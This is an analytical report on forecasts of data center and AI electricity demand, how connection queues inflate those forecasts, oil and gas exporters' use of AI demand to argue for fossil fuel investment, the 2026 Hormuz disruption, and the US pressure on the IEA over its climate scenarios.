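The forecasts for individual regions did worse. The IEA expected data centers to use around 300 TWh in China and almost 150 TWh in the European Union by 2026. Its later estimates for 2025 are 117 TWh for China and 72 TWh for all of Europe. It also forecast almost 260 TWh for the United States, which brings the three regional forecasts to about 710 TWh, more than its base-case forecast for the entire world, excluding cryptocurrencies. Some of the regional forecasts must have covered more equipment than the later estimates do, or started from a much higher figure.

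The IEA's more recent forecasts have held up so far. Its 2025 report put 2024 consumption at 415 TWh, according to NS Energy's *Energy and AI key findings from the IEA*, and consumption then grew 17% in 2025, in line with the IEA's projection. One year is an easy test, since most of the servers for 2025 were already on order when the report came out.

### Forecasts that were too low

The same 2024 report underestimated growth in the United States. It forecast that US data centers' electricity use would rise from around 200 TWh in 2022 to almost 260 TWh in 2026, or less than 7% a year. By the IEA's later estimates, US use grew by 22% in 2025 alone, to 224 TWh. The forecast for 2026 may still turn out close, but only because the report also overestimated use in 2022, which would offset the low growth rate.

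Total US electricity demand has also grown faster than expected. In January 2024 the IEA forecast average growth of 1% a year for 2025 and 2026. The IEA's *Electricity Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026) forecasts close to 2% for 2026. Data centers are only one cause, but growth at nearly twice the forecast rate matters to a power industry after two decades of flat demand.

AI probably grew faster than the IEA expected. In its 2024 report, the IEA estimated that the AI servers Nvidia shipped in 2023 would use 7.3 TWh a year, and it expected the AI industry to use at least ten times as much by 2026, or at least 73 TWh. AI-focused data centers may have used as much as 155 TWh in 2025, though this figure includes cooling and older machines. The IEA's overall forecast was still too high, which suggests that it overestimated electricity use in the rest of the industry.

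Other forecasters have repeatedly raised their numbers. Xie and colleagues show that the consultancy McKinsey published three forecasts of US data center capacity in March, September and December 2024, each higher than the last. US utilities raised their five-year forecasts of added peak demand from 38 GW to 128 GW within a year. Metered demand would have to exceed the earlier forecasts to prove that they were too low, because the revised ones could be wrong.

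### Why connection queues overstate demand

A connection request costs a developer little compared with a data center, and an early place in the queue can be very valuable. Developers therefore ask several utilities about the same project and build wherever they can get power soonest or most cheaply. Each utility sees a separate customer. Xie and colleagues regard this as sensible behavior, but it inflates any regional or national total that counts the requests as separate projects.

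Many requests also come from speculators who have no tenant, no chips and sometimes no financing. Even serious developers tend to ask for more power than they will use. They fill a building with servers over several years, and the IEA notes that they often oversize the connection at the beginning. A planner can correct for all of this with a simple calculation:

*Likely demand = power requested ÷ number of places each project applies × share of projects built × share of requested power used*

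Take 100 GW of requests, with each project filed in three places. The inputs are illustrative.

1. Removing the duplicates leaves 33.3 GW of distinct projects.
2. If developers build half of them, 16.7 GW remains.
3. If the finished sites draw 70% of the power they asked for, demand is 11.7 GW.

The original total was more than eight times too high, although no single assumption was extreme. The answer is very sensitive to all three:

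| Places each project applies | Share built | Share of requested power used | Demand from 100 GW of requests (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100 |
| 1.5 | 75% | 80% | 40 |
| 3 | 50% | 70% | 12 |
| 5 | 25% | 50% | 2.5 |

Nobody has good measurements of the first two inputs for data centers. Power plants offer a rough guide, because their developers also enter several queues at once. Historically, less than a quarter of the wind, solar and storage projects that applied have gone into operation. At the end of 2025, 1,312 GW of generation and 749 GW of storage were waiting for connections in the United States, according to Mughees and colleagues. Grid planners don't count all of that as future supply, and requests from data centers deserve the same caution. The IEA found another clue in satellite images, which show that only about a fifth of the gas plants US developers have proposed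 at data center sites have reached land clearing or construction.

The correction also works differently for a single utility than for a country. Suppose a developer files a 1 GW project with three utilities and has an even chance of building it, so each utility has a one-in-six chance of getting the site. The formula gives each utility 0.12 GW of expected demand, but the actual demand will be either zero or about 0.7 GW. A national planner can rely on the average across hundreds of projects, while a utility with two or three large applicants has to find out which of them will actually build there.

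### What planners make of the requests

Data centers accounted for about 90 GW of the 128 GW in the utilities' forecasts. That is 18 GW a year over five years, close to the 20 GW of AI servers the IEA expects manufacturers to add worldwide each year. The United States has a little under half of the world's data center capacity, so it would need far more than its present share of the chips to match the forecasts.

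The energy figures also suggest that the utilities' 90 GW is too high, but less decisively. If the 90 GW is the size of the connections and sites use half of it on average, it would add about 390 TWh a year. Berkeley Lab's central forecast is that US data centre use will grow by 457 TWh between 2024 and 2030, while the IEA forecasts 243 TWh. The utilities' number would therefore be plausible if Berkeley Lab is right. If the 90 GW is actual peak demand and sites average 80% of it, it would add about 630 TWh, which is more than either forecast. Golden and colleagues, who cite the count, describe it as peak demand. The utilities therefore seem to have taken many requests at close to face value, and those that earn a return on what they build have little reason to question them.

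Estimates of growth in Texas's electricity demand differ widely. Large users have requested more than 230 GW, and Crosier and colleagues cite a count of roughly 100 GW of planned data centers. In 2025 the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, forecast 33 GW of new demand from AI and cryptocurrency data centers by 2031. It now projects that the state's peak demand could reach 175 GW by 2032, nearly double the record. ERCOT publishes both the large loads that transmission companies report and its own adjusted figures, so readers can see how much it discounts the reports. In their model, Crosier and colleagues assumed 6 GW of new data center demand a year as a compromise between the reported and adjusted figures.

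Even if ERCOT forecast the average correctly, actual demand could vary widely because a few enormous projects make up much of the total. Crosier and colleagues fitted a statistical distribution to the sizes of Texas data centers. Most are below 0.5 GW and the mean is 0.225 GW, but the standard deviation is 1.54 GW. With about 26 new sites a year, those figures imply average yearly additions of 6 GW, with a standard deviation of about 8 GW. Over six years, the expected total is 36 GW with a standard deviation of about 20 GW, so one or two campuses can make the difference between too many power plants and too few in Texas.

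Britain's queue of 50 GW for 140 data centers should be discounted in a similar way. The worked example's inputs would reduce it to about 6 GW, which would still be 13% of the country's peak demand.

Xie and colleagues recommend that planners stop treating every request alike and update their forecasts as projects pass definite milestones toward construction. Signed contracts are even stronger evidence. Meta has agreed to cover the costs of three gas plants with about 2.26 GW of capacity for its Louisiana campus, as well as up to 1.5 GW of solar power, so the local utility can rely on Meta more than on a developer who has only submitted a request. The project also more than doubled in size after its announcement, so a planner who had routinely halved the original figure would have badly underestimated its demand.

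### What could push demand above the forecasts

AI agents are the most likely cause of higher demand, and customers are already paying for heavier use. Over the past year, the major AI providers' revenue grew fivefold while their active users tripled. The IEA's satellite tracking shows that capacity at the most advanced AI sites more than tripled in 18 months.

The supply limits that hold down the IEA's projection for 2030 could also ease if new factories for memory chips, turbines and transformers open on time. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, which gives their makers a reason to expand.

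AI companies have promised to buy a great deal of computing. Fortune (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's November 2026 securities filing disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Data center builders can show commitments this large to their lenders, and the commitments make demand more certain than a press release would. But Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion. At that rate the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue, so the company can meet them only if its sales keep growing quickly. If they don't grow fast enough, it will have to renegotiate, and some planned sites will lose their main customer.

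### What could hold demand below them

Technology companies need outside money for their data centers, so electricity demand depends on the confidence of lenders and shareholders, which fell in the autumn of 2026. An index of chip makers' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* by 24/7 Wall St. (2026). After the worst day, November 5, Reuters (2026) reported in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* that investors were worried about financing and returns on AI spending, and feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data center construction.

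Falling share prices take time to reduce electricity demand, because companies tend to finish half-built buildings and install the chips they have ordered. A year of investment at the 2026 level pays for sites that use at most about 75 TWh a year. Cutting that investment by a third for one year would lower annual demand by up to 25 TWh, less than 3% of the IEA's projection for 2030. A slump lasting several years would reduce demand more. Demand in the IEA's Headwinds Case is 12% below the Base Case in 2030 and 21% below it in 2035.

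The IEA has also used share prices to gauge how investors expect AI to affect energy companies. It found that AI has not raised share prices across the sector since the launch of ChatGPT, because its demand is too small a share of total energy use. Makers of gas turbines and electrical equipment, some nuclear companies and some energy startups have become much more closely tied to AI. They would suffer most if the boom ended, so they have strong reasons to hope that the high forecasts are right.

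Local opposition works more slowly than a market crash and is harder to model. A blocked project may move to another county or state, which lowers one utility's forecast and raises another's but changes the national total little. Opposition reduces total demand only if it spreads so widely that developers run out of places to build, or if the delays outlast their financing.

Efficiency could also improve faster than forecasters expect, as it did in the 2010s. In 2024 the IEA used an estimate of 2.9 watt-hours per ChatGPT request to calculate that adding AI to every Google search would use almost 10 TWh more a year. OpenAI later gave a figure of 0.34 watt-hours for an average query, less than an eighth of that estimate. A forecast that multiplied searches by the earlier energy estimate would have been far too high within two years, although total consumption still rose.

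### Which claims are solid

For the next year or two, the forecast of data centers' total electricity use worldwide is the most reliable figure in the debate. They will almost certainly use around 2% of the world's electricity, because manufacturers have already taken the equipment orders and builders have started work on the sites. Claims that the share will reach 5 or 10% in that time are wrong.

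The plausible range for 2030 is wider, from about 2.5% of expected world demand in the IEA's lowest case to 3.5% using Berkeley Lab's higher forecast for the United States. Consumption is therefore very likely to grow strongly and remain a small part of the total, but any single figure for 2030 could easily be off by a fifth. For 2035, the top of the IEA's widest range is more than twice the bottom. A government that uses a 2035 figure to defend a 30-year gas contract or a weaker climate goal is relying on a guess about what people will pay for AI.

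National forecasts are less reliable than global ones, because companies can move their sites between countries and because the counts differ. For the United States, the highest credible forecast for 2030 is about twice the lowest. All the forecasts show data centers growing quickly, which supports planning for more power, but they are too imprecise to determine how many plants the government should approve. The IEA's earlier figures for China and Europe are a reason for even more caution outside the United States.

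For a single utility, current data center demand can be indisputable even when the forecast is nearly worthless. Ireland's data centers used only 5.3 TWh in 2022, but that was 17% of the country's electricity. In Northern Virginia, a power line fault in July 2026 caused data centers drawing more than 3 GW to disconnect within moments, which confirmed that the load exists. Demand there in 2032 depends on a handful of companies, and a utility can learn more about it from their construction sites, equipment orders and signed contracts than from the length of its connection queue.

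## How do oil and gas exporters use AI demand?

Oil and gas exporters cite AI's need for electricity as a reason to keep investing in fossil fuels while the world also builds renewables and nuclear power. This view is often called energy addition, because new sources add to old ones instead of replacing them. Its best-known advocate is Sultan Al Jaber, who runs the Abu Dhabi National Oil Company (ADNOC), chairs the renewable energy company Masdar and presided over COP28, the 2023 UN climate conference in Dubai. His argument is reasonable for gas in some countries, above all the United States, but it gives almost no support for investing in oil. The 2026 disruption of shipping through the Strait of Hormuz also weakened the case for gas in countries that import it.

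### Al Jaber's speeches, 2023 to 2025

In March 2023, before COP28, Al Jaber urged energy executives at CERAWeek, a yearly conference in Houston, to "decarbonize quicker", according to the UAE Embassy's *COP28 President-Designate Emphasizes Importance of Energy Industry as Part of Solution* (2023). In November 2024, he talked about how to supply a surge in demand at ADIPEC, the yearly oil and gas conference that ADNOC hosts in Abu Dhabi. "No single source of energy is going to be enough", he said, according to The National's *Providing sustainable energy 'more important than ever', Dr Sultan Al Jaber says* (2024). He asked for renewables, nuclear power and gas together, but did not mention oil in that list. The newspaper cited the IEA's worst-case figure of 1,000 TWh for 2026 alongside his remarks.

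Sultan Al Jaber also called for at least $1.5 trillion a year of investment in the power sector, as quoted in Sustainability Middle East News' *Dr. Sultan Al Jaber Urges Energy Sector to Drive Sustainable Socioeconomic Growth* (2024).

Al Jaber put the argument more sharply at CERAWeek in March 2025. "The race for AI supremacy is essentially an energy play", he said, according to Elhadary, in *Positive Energy and Pragmatic Actions Needed to Drive Global Growth*. He supported this with three numbers of uneven quality:

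- He said ChatGPT uses ten times as much energy as a Google search. That matches the early estimate, which is far above the average OpenAI later reported.
- He expected US data centers to triple their demand by 2030 and take more than 10% of the country's electricity. Berkeley Lab's central forecast is 11.8%, while the IEA's lower forecast would come to about 8%.
- He said world electricity demand would rise from 9,000 to 15,000 GW by 2035, or about 70%. But 9,000 GW drawn all year would be 79,000 TWh, almost three times what the world uses.

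The last two figures appear to be for generating capacity. Capacity grows faster than consumption when much of it is wind and solar, because those plants produce at full power only part of the time. The IEA's forecast for 2030 implies consumption will grow by about 3.3% a year, which would be 38% over ten years.

In the same speech, Al Jaber said oil demand would rise from 103 million to at least 109 million barrels a day by 2035, and he linked that growth to a world population of almost 9 billion. Later in the speech, he said AI would increase the need for electricity and presented it as an opportunity for XRG, ADNOC's new international investment company.

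At the Atlantic Council's Global Energy Forum in Washington in June 2025, Sultan Al Jaber called for a "pragmatic pause" on decommissioning power plants, Emirates7 reports. Gulf Today's *UAE US enjoying a powerhouse partnership says Sultan Al Jaber* (2025) describes the request more narrowly, as a pause on early retirements. He wanted gas and nuclear plants to run around the clock, supported by renewables and storage.

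A pause on closures is the quickest of the measures he proposed. An old plant already has turbines and a grid connection, so it can supply power years before a new one could. But most of the US plants due to close burn coal, so a pause would raise emissions and do little for gas sales. A pause that keeps a plant open only until a named replacement starts up is also a much smaller concession than one with no end date.

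Al Jaber told the Washington audience that the United States could need another 50 to 150 GW of power capacity by 2030. If US data centers keep using their capacity at the current rate, the IEA's forecast implies about 56 GW of new data centers between 2024 and 2030, and Berkeley Lab's implies about 106 GW. Both figures fall within his range, though its upper end is well above either. He also counted more than 2,600 GW of planned generation waiting in connection queues. Like the queues of data centers, that total includes many projects that developers will never build.

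His proposals came from a roadmap that XRG and MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund that invests in AI, had written with the Atlantic Council. It recommended faster permits, better grids and more investment in gas, nuclear and renewable power. Abu Dhabi would earn money from most of these recommendations. XRG is a partner in the largest liquefied natural gas (LNG) plant in Texas, which cools gas into a liquid for shipping, and Masdar had 5.5 GW of clean power in the United States. This financial interest is a reason to check the demand figures, though many people with nothing to sell give the same advice about transformers and permits.

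### One forecast for every fuel

At ADIPEC in November 2025, Al Jaber presented AI as one part of a general rise in energy demand. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Under the patronage of the UAE President, Mansour bin Zayed inaugurates ADIPEC* (2025) gives his forecasts for 2040. Power for data centers would grow fourfold, 1.5 billion people would move to cities, more than 2 billion air conditioners would come into use, and the world's airline fleet would double. He therefore expected renewables to more than double, LNG to grow by 50%, and oil to stay above 100 million barrels a day, which he called "energy reinforcement not replacement".

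In the speech, Al Jaber attributed oil's future to transport and, increasingly, to materials such as plastics, and jet fuel's growth to aviation, not to AI. But a listener could easily conclude that AI requires all of it. Bloomberg's *Adnoc CEO Says AI Raises Energy Investment Needs to $4 Trillion* (2025) made that connection in its headline. According to The National's *Adnoc calls for 'massive' investment in energy to fuel global data centres* (2025), the $4 trillion a year covers grids, data centers and every source of energy. In the IEA's central projection, data centers require about $780 billion a year, less than a fifth of that sum.

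Fear of a glut gave producers an immediate reason to talk about the long term. Bloomberg reported Al Jaber's view that long-term growth would outlast the oversupply of oil, and Gas Outlook's *Energy leaders bullish on fossil fuel demand at ADIPEC* (2025) found similar confidence among other speakers. Senior officials from the United States, Saudi Arabia and Qatar also addressed the opening session, according to Energy Connects' *Global energy ministers agree* (2025), whose headline summarizes their message as a need for more power. The trade journal MEES (2025) made the strongest claim, writing that the idea of an imminent move away from hydrocarbons was "rapidly losing traction" as estimates of AI's demand rose.

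MEES was describing industry opinion, which higher estimates can change. The estimates are weaker evidence about the transition itself, because more electricity demand delays a move away from fossil fuels only if fossil fuels supply it or if it uses clean power that would otherwise have replaced them.

### From fourfold to sixfold

Two months later, Al Jaber raised the forecast. At Abu Dhabi Sustainability Week in January 2026, he said data centers' power demand would increase sixfold over 15 years, according to AAP's *The corridor to the future runs through the UAE* (2026), a Masdar press release. Newspapers reported the equivalent figure of 500% growth. The release gives no starting year or source for the sixfold figure.

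If both of Al Jaber's forecasts start from the 485 TWh of 2025, the fourfold growth he forecast in November means about 1,900 TWh by 2040, and the sixfold growth he forecast in January means about 2,900 TWh. The IEA's cases stop at 2035, but extending their growth rates for the early 2030s to 2040 would give about 1,500 TWh in the Base Case and 2,650 TWh in the Lift-Off Case. Al Jaber's November figure falls between the two, and his January figure is above both. Nobody can rule out either of his forecasts so far ahead, but sixfold growth would require 15 years of rapid AI adoption with few shortages of chips or power.

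Journalists interpreted another sentence in the speech in two ways: "Over 70 percent of this energy will still come from hydrocarbons." The National's *AI growth to drive 500% surge in data centre power demand* applied the figure to electricity for data centers, while World Oil's *ADNOC CEO signals hydrocarbons' role in powering AI growth* (2026) applied it to all the energy the world will need. Masdar's release supports the second reading, because it shows that Al Jaber had just listed air travel, cities, heating, cooling and industry.

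Coal, oil and gas supply about 80% of the world's energy today, so 70% is a plausible forecast for all energy if countries change course slowly. That figure is already too high for data centers. In its 2025 report on energy and AI, the IEA estimated that coal and gas supplied about 56% of data centers' electricity and expected that share to fall.

### The case for gas

A gas plant can run at any hour and adjust its output as demand changes. It emits roughly half as much carbon dioxide per unit of electricity as a coal plant, before counting methane leaks. Developers can also build one beside a data center to avoid the long wait for a grid connection.

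The economics of AI also favor gas. A leading AI data center costs around $45,000 per kilowatt, mostly for computers that will soon be out of date. If a developer writes that off over five years, each kilowatt costs $9,000 a year, compared with at most $876 for electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The five years and the electricity price are illustrative, but the gap is so wide that the exact values hardly matter. The developer could pay double for power and still gain if the site opened a few months earlier. A supplier that can deliver reliable power early will therefore find customers, even when its electricity is expensive.

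However, this reasoning applies to any power source that is available early. Solar panels with batteries, an existing nuclear plant or a better grid connection could all meet the same need. Al Jaber's own companies are an example. At Abu Dhabi Sustainability Week he spoke of the first solar plants that run around the clock, and nuclear reactors already provide a quarter of the UAE's power. The National reported that the UAE expects to add more than 22 GW of clean capacity by 2031 to meet rising demand from data centers. Electricity from those plants also leaves the country with more gas to export.

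In *The way we consume energy is changing*, Al Jarwan (October 2026) made a more modest version of the exporters' case. He argued from Abu Dhabi's experience that, as demand rises, the right mix of sources matters more than which one grows fastest. That is a sensible principle for planning a grid, but it doesn't settle how much of the mix should be gas, which depends on what each country already has.

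### Which fuels supply data centers

Al Jaber said at ADIPEC in 2025 that gas provides more than a quarter of the baseload power that data centers need, meaning power that runs continuously. The number agrees with the IEA's estimate for all of their electricity. The IEA's 2025 report gives these approximate shares:

| | Coal | Gas | Renewables | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 30% | 26% | 27% | 15% |
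| United States | 15% | Over 40% | 24% | 20% |
| China | 70% | Very little | 20% | 10% |

The IEA expected renewables to meet nearly half of the growth in data centers' electricity demand to 2030, and gas and coal together to meet more than 40%. Fossil fuels would then supply about half of data centers' electricity in 2030.

Gas does best in the United States, where the IEA expected it to generate about 130 TWh more a year for data centers by 2030, compared with 110 TWh more from renewables. American utilities have plenty of domestic gas, a large fleet of gas plants, and pipelines that can supply new ones. Existing plants can also run more hours a year without new equipment, although that does not help on the hottest afternoons, when they are all already running.

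China is the second-largest market, but it has no particular reason to import more LNG for AI. Its data centers rely on coal, and the IEA expected renewables and nuclear power to supply about 60% of their electricity by 2035.

Even a high estimate of AI's demand for gas is small compared with the world market. A modern plant turns about half of the energy in gas into electricity, so a billion cubic meters generates roughly 5 TWh. The IEA projected in 2025 that gas would supply 175 TWh more to data centers by 2035, which would take about 35 billion cubic meters a year, while the world burns about 4,200 billion. If gas supplied all the growth in data centers' electricity use to 2030, that would take about 93 billion cubic meters a year, or a little over 2% of present consumption.

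Al Jaber forecasts 50% growth in LNG by 2040, which would add around 275 billion cubic meters a year to a trade of about 550 billion. The extra gas for data centers would account for about an eighth of that increase if all of it traveled by ship, but most of it will come through American pipelines. LNG exporters therefore have to rely mainly on Asian industry, heating and ordinary power stations for growth.

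### The shortage of gas turbines

Developers need turbines to run new data centers on gas, and turbines are in short supply. Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, make most of the world's large gas turbines. The wait is around five years, so a turbine ordered at the end of 2026 would start running in about 2031, too late to count toward any forecast for 2030. Al Jaber said in 2025 that the shortage had become "a choke point" and was pushing up electricity prices.

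He presented this as a reason to invest more, and turbine makers are expanding. But it is also a reason for governments choosing what to build this decade to doubt that gas is the fast option. Some developers avoid the wait by installing many small turbines or engines, which usually burn more fuel for the same electricity. Others have reserved production slots with manufacturers.

On-site power plants will probably supply only a limited part of the growth in data centers' electricity use. The IEA thinks 15 to 27 GW of these plants could be running by 2030. After allowing for spare generation, that would support roughly 9 to 21 GW of data centers. At the industry's average rate of use, those data centers would consume about 40 to 90 TWh a year, or 8 to 19% of the expected growth.

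The turbine shortage also affects exporters' other customers. A utility in Vietnam or the Philippines that wants to switch from coal to imported gas now competes for turbines with American technology companies that can pay far more. If it keeps its coal plants or builds solar farms instead, the gas exporter loses a buyer. AI could therefore reduce demand for LNG in some countries while raising demand for gas in the United States.

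### Why the argument does not extend to oil

Oil provides less than 3% of the world's electricity, and data centers use it mainly as diesel for backup generators. The IEA's Base Case adds 708 TWh to data centers' consumption between 2025 and 2035. Even if oil supplied 3% of that, or about 21 TWh, the extra demand would be around 85,000 barrels a day, since a barrel burned in a power station yields roughly 0.7 MWh. Al Jaber told CERAWeek that the world would need at least 6 million more barrels a day by 2035. AI would account for less than 2% of that increase.

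AI could raise oil demand indirectly by making people richer, so that they fly and buy more. It could also lower demand through better logistics or self-driving electric cars. Forecasters have no reliable way to estimate the net effect, and these changes have little to do with powering data centers.

Some exporters therefore have more to gain from AI demand than others. Qatar sells mostly gas, so it benefits when power stations burn more LNG. Saudi Arabia depends far more on crude oil, and AI gives its customers hardly any reason to buy more. It is also one of the few countries that burn a lot of oil for electricity, and it has been trying to replace that oil with gas and solar power. The UAE has the widest interest in AI, since it sells oil and gas, invests in American power, owns a global renewables company and is building a very large AI campus.

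### How much of the growth is AI?

The IEA expects world electricity use to grow by roughly 5,000 TWh between 2025 and 2030. Data centers account for about 465 TWh (9%) of that increase, and AI-focused data centers alone for at least 310 TWh (about 6%).

Exporters are right that electricity demand is growing quickly, but most of that growth, and most of the need for new grids and power plants, would occur without AI. Factories and air conditioners add more to demand than AI does, which weakens the argument for treating AI as the deciding reason for a global change of policy.

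The forecast also assumes that AI demand keeps growing as the IEA expects. In October 2026, a survey for that year's ADIPEC conference found that 81% of energy executives thought current forecasts underestimated AI's power demand (Essaid, 2026, *AI power demand underestimated, say 81% of energy executives*). The executives may know of orders that forecasters have missed. But they work in the industry that would sell the power, and past forecasts of computing's electricity use were more often too high than too low. Even if data centers' electricity use grew by twice as much as the IEA expects, it would make up about 17% of the total increase, which would also be larger.

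### The Hormuz crisis

Before 2026, tankers carried about a fifth of the world's oil and a fifth of its LNG through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage out of the Persian Gulf. During the US and Israeli war with Iran, Iranian attacks on ships made most shipping companies unwilling to enter. Crude exports from the region fell by around 12 million barrels a day between February and May, according to *Beyond Production* (2026), an analysis from the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington. That was more than a tenth of world demand.

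Producers recovered much of the loss. Saudi Arabia and the UAE sent more oil through pipelines that bypass the strait, and tankers began shuttling oil out of the Gulf and transferring it to other tankers off Fujairah or Oman. By early November the shortfall was under 3 million barrels a day. Each shuttled cargo needs two ships, and a transfer can take more than a week. LNG is much harder to reroute, because it needs special terminals and ships, and Qatar has no pipeline that could take its LNG exports around the strait.

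The crisis dominated ADIPEC in November 2026. AI was still prominent, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, featured at the opening, according to dmg events' *HE Dr Sultan Al Jaber and Sam Altman highlight energy, AI* (2026). But *Energy security, AI and supply deals take centre stage* (Rahman, 2026) describes a conference focused on the war and the use of AI in oil and gas operations. In his keynote, Al Jaber presented AI mainly as a tool. Al Bayan's *سلطان الجابر* (2026) reports that ADNOC had partnered with OpenAI and the Abu Dhabi company G42 to improve its oilfields, wells and trading.

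Al Jaber spoke mainly about delivery. *ADIPEC 2026 opens in Abu Dhabi* (Waters, 2026) quotes him as saying that energy security "is now also measured at the point of delivery". Since the disruption began, the world had drawn nearly a billion barrels from its stocks, about ten days of consumption. Diesel stocks in some markets were at their lowest for the season in 35 years. Logistics had risen from less than 5% of the cost of a barrel to more than 30%. AGSI traces similar figures to an OPEC report, which gives them for freight and insurance on Middle Eastern crude going to East Asia at the end of October. Freight rates had fallen again by mid-November.

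He also described an LNG shortfall of 600 billion cubic feet (17 billion cubic meters) in some markets. That much gas could generate about 85 TWh of electricity. Electricity use by the world's data centers grew by about 70 TWh in 2025. For an importing country, the interruption of one shipping route could therefore matter more than a year of data center growth.

Exporters had argued that AI needs firm power and that gas provides it. But a gas plant is firm only while fuel reaches it, and the crisis showed that a reliable plant can have an unreliable supply. American data centers supplied by domestic pipelines kept their gas, though they might have to pay more for it, while data centers in Japan or Pakistan relied on grids whose gas arrives by sea. For countries like these, the crisis strengthened the case for power sources that need no regular fuel shipments, including wind, solar and also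 nuclear, since reactors refuel only every year or two. It also strengthened the case for domestic coal, so it did not automatically help the climate.

Exporters concluded that the world should invest more in their fuels and in ways to transport them. Al Jaber asked for larger strategic stocks, more refining close to customers, and infrastructure built before it is needed. ADNOC announced major investments in gas at home and in LNG abroad. Storage and alternative routes would make imported gas more secure, and countries that already depend on it should want both. But they also add to the cost of the gas, and an importer has to include that when deciding what to build for a new data center.

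LNG from outside the Gulf avoids the strait, which makes XRG's stake in Texas more valuable. Relying on this LNG also creates a conflict in the exporters' case. If more American gas is exported to replace what importers lost, data centers that want to burn it in Texas or Louisiana will have to outbid buyers in Europe and Asia.

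## How did AI demand enter the dispute over the International Energy Agency?

The United States, the world's largest exporter of natural gas, has taken its campaign against climate policy to the IEA. In February 2026 Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, gave the agency about a year to abandon its work on net zero emissions or lose the United States as a member. AI demand entered the dispute mainly as a subject on which both sides could agree, and it played little part in Wright's threat. At a single meeting, the agency made AI demand one of its official priorities and dropped climate change from them.

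### Why the scenarios carry weight

The IEA's analyses can move markets, as Schonhardt notes in *Europe defies Trump team over IEA climate fight* (2026). They have more authority than outlooks from OPEC or oil companies because the IEA has no fuel to sell and its members include both importers and exporters.

The *World Energy Outlook* gives several scenarios so that governments and investors can make choices "consistent with their goals", according to IISD's *Five Lessons From the IEA's 2025 World Energy Outlook*. Many readers instead pick one scenario and treat it as the agency's prediction.

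The IEA's Stated Policies Scenario angered American officials because, by 2024, it showed world demand for coal, oil and gas each peaking before 2030. A lender who believes that will hesitate to finance an oil project that needs 30 years of sales, and some Republicans complained that the IEA was discouraging investment in fossil fuels.

### How the IEA took up AI

The IEA began working on AI before Donald Trump returned to the White House. In December 2024 it held a global conference on energy and AI for governments, power companies and the technology industry. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, Fatih Birol, the agency's executive director, told leaders that "there is no AI without energy – specifically electricity". Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) reports his warning that many data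 center projects could be delayed or canceled unless governments worked with the power and technology industries on their electricity supply.

Birol also announced an Observatory on Energy, AI and Data Centres to collect data on AI's electricity needs and on how energy companies use AI. The IEA scheduled the observatory's launch for April 10, 2025, the same day as its special report *Energy and AI*. The report's successor, *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, came out in April 2026.

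In November 2025 Birol said that investment in data centers would reach $580 billion that year, while the world spent $540 billion on oil supply, according to Argus Media's *Age of electricity has arrived* (2025).

The investment comparison is easy to mistake for a comparison of energy. Data center investment goes mostly into computers, whereas spending on oil supply produces fuel. The world uses around 103 million barrels of oil a day. At roughly 1.7 MWh a barrel, that oil contains about 130 times as much energy as the electricity data centers use. A climate campaigner could cite the two investment figures as evidence that investors are turning away from oil, and an exporter could cite them as evidence that oil is underfunded.

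### The threat and the revived scenario

In July 2025 Wright told Bloomberg that the IEA's modeling of a peak in fossil fuels was "total nonsense". He said the United States would either reform the agency or withdraw its support, according to The Irish Times' *Oil and gas demand to rise for 25 years without global change* (2025).

Four months later the IEA brought back the Current Policies Scenario, in which oil and gas demand keep rising for decades. The agency had dropped the scenario in 2020 because it found it "difficult to imagine" the world following such a path. The climate news site Carbon Brief explains in *Fossil-fuel use will peak before 2030* (2025) that the scenario will come true only if Japan and South Korea fail to carry out their latest electricity plans, EU countries miss their pledges to close coal plants, and electric cars never rise above their present low share of sales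 in India or the United States. The IEA warned against calling the scenario "business as usual", because business as usual in much of the energy system now means continued rapid change.

The 2025 outlook gave these results:

| | Current Policies | Stated Policies | Net Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil demand | 11% above the present level by 2050 | Peaks around 2030 | Falls steeply |
| Gas demand | 31% above the present level by 2050 | Rises until 2035, then levels off | Falls steeply |
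| Coal demand | A fifth below the present level by 2050 | At or near its peak | Falls steeply |
| Electricity demand by 2035 | About 40% higher | About 40% higher | More than 50% higher |
| Global warming | 2.9°C by 2100 | 2.5°C by 2100 | Peaks at about 1.65°C, back to 1.5°C by 2100 |

Electricity demand grows about equally fast in the first two scenarios and fastest in the third. A boom in data centers is therefore no reason to think Current Policies is more likely than the others. Future oil demand depends much more on transport, which Birol said accounts for 45% of the world's oil use (St. John, 2025, *The world isn't ready for the electricity surge that's coming, IEA warns*). In disputing peak oil, Wright is in effect disputing forecasts about electric cars.

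The IEA denied that American pressure had led it to revive the scenario. It said the outlook had become more uncertain and that all its member governments had expressed interest in multiple scenarios. New Energy World quotes Birol's explanation that government policies now "diverge substantially".

### The February 2026 ministerial

Energy ministers from the member countries meet at the IEA every two years. Before the meeting of February 18 and 19, 2026, Wright said the agency was behaving like a "climate advocacy organization". He added, "We don't need a net-zero scenario" (Le Gentil and Camut, 2026, *US threatens to quit International Energy Agency*). The month before, Trump had announced that the United States would leave the UN climate convention.

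On the first day, Wright asked the other members to help "push the IEA to drop the climate". Thomet (2026), in *US energy chief says IEA must 'drop' focus on climate change*, also quotes his complaint about a "climate cult" devoted to "energy subtraction", the opposite of the energy addition that Al Jaber and other exporters promote.

On the second day, Wright said the United States would use all its pressure to move the IEA away from net zero "in the next year or so" and would leave if that failed, according to AFP's *US threatens to leave IEA if net zero focus remains* (2026). In remarks quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Chris Wright gives IEA one year to ditch 'net-zero' climate agenda* (2026), he said other countries could follow any agenda they liked, but an agency founded for energy security should stick to that purpose.

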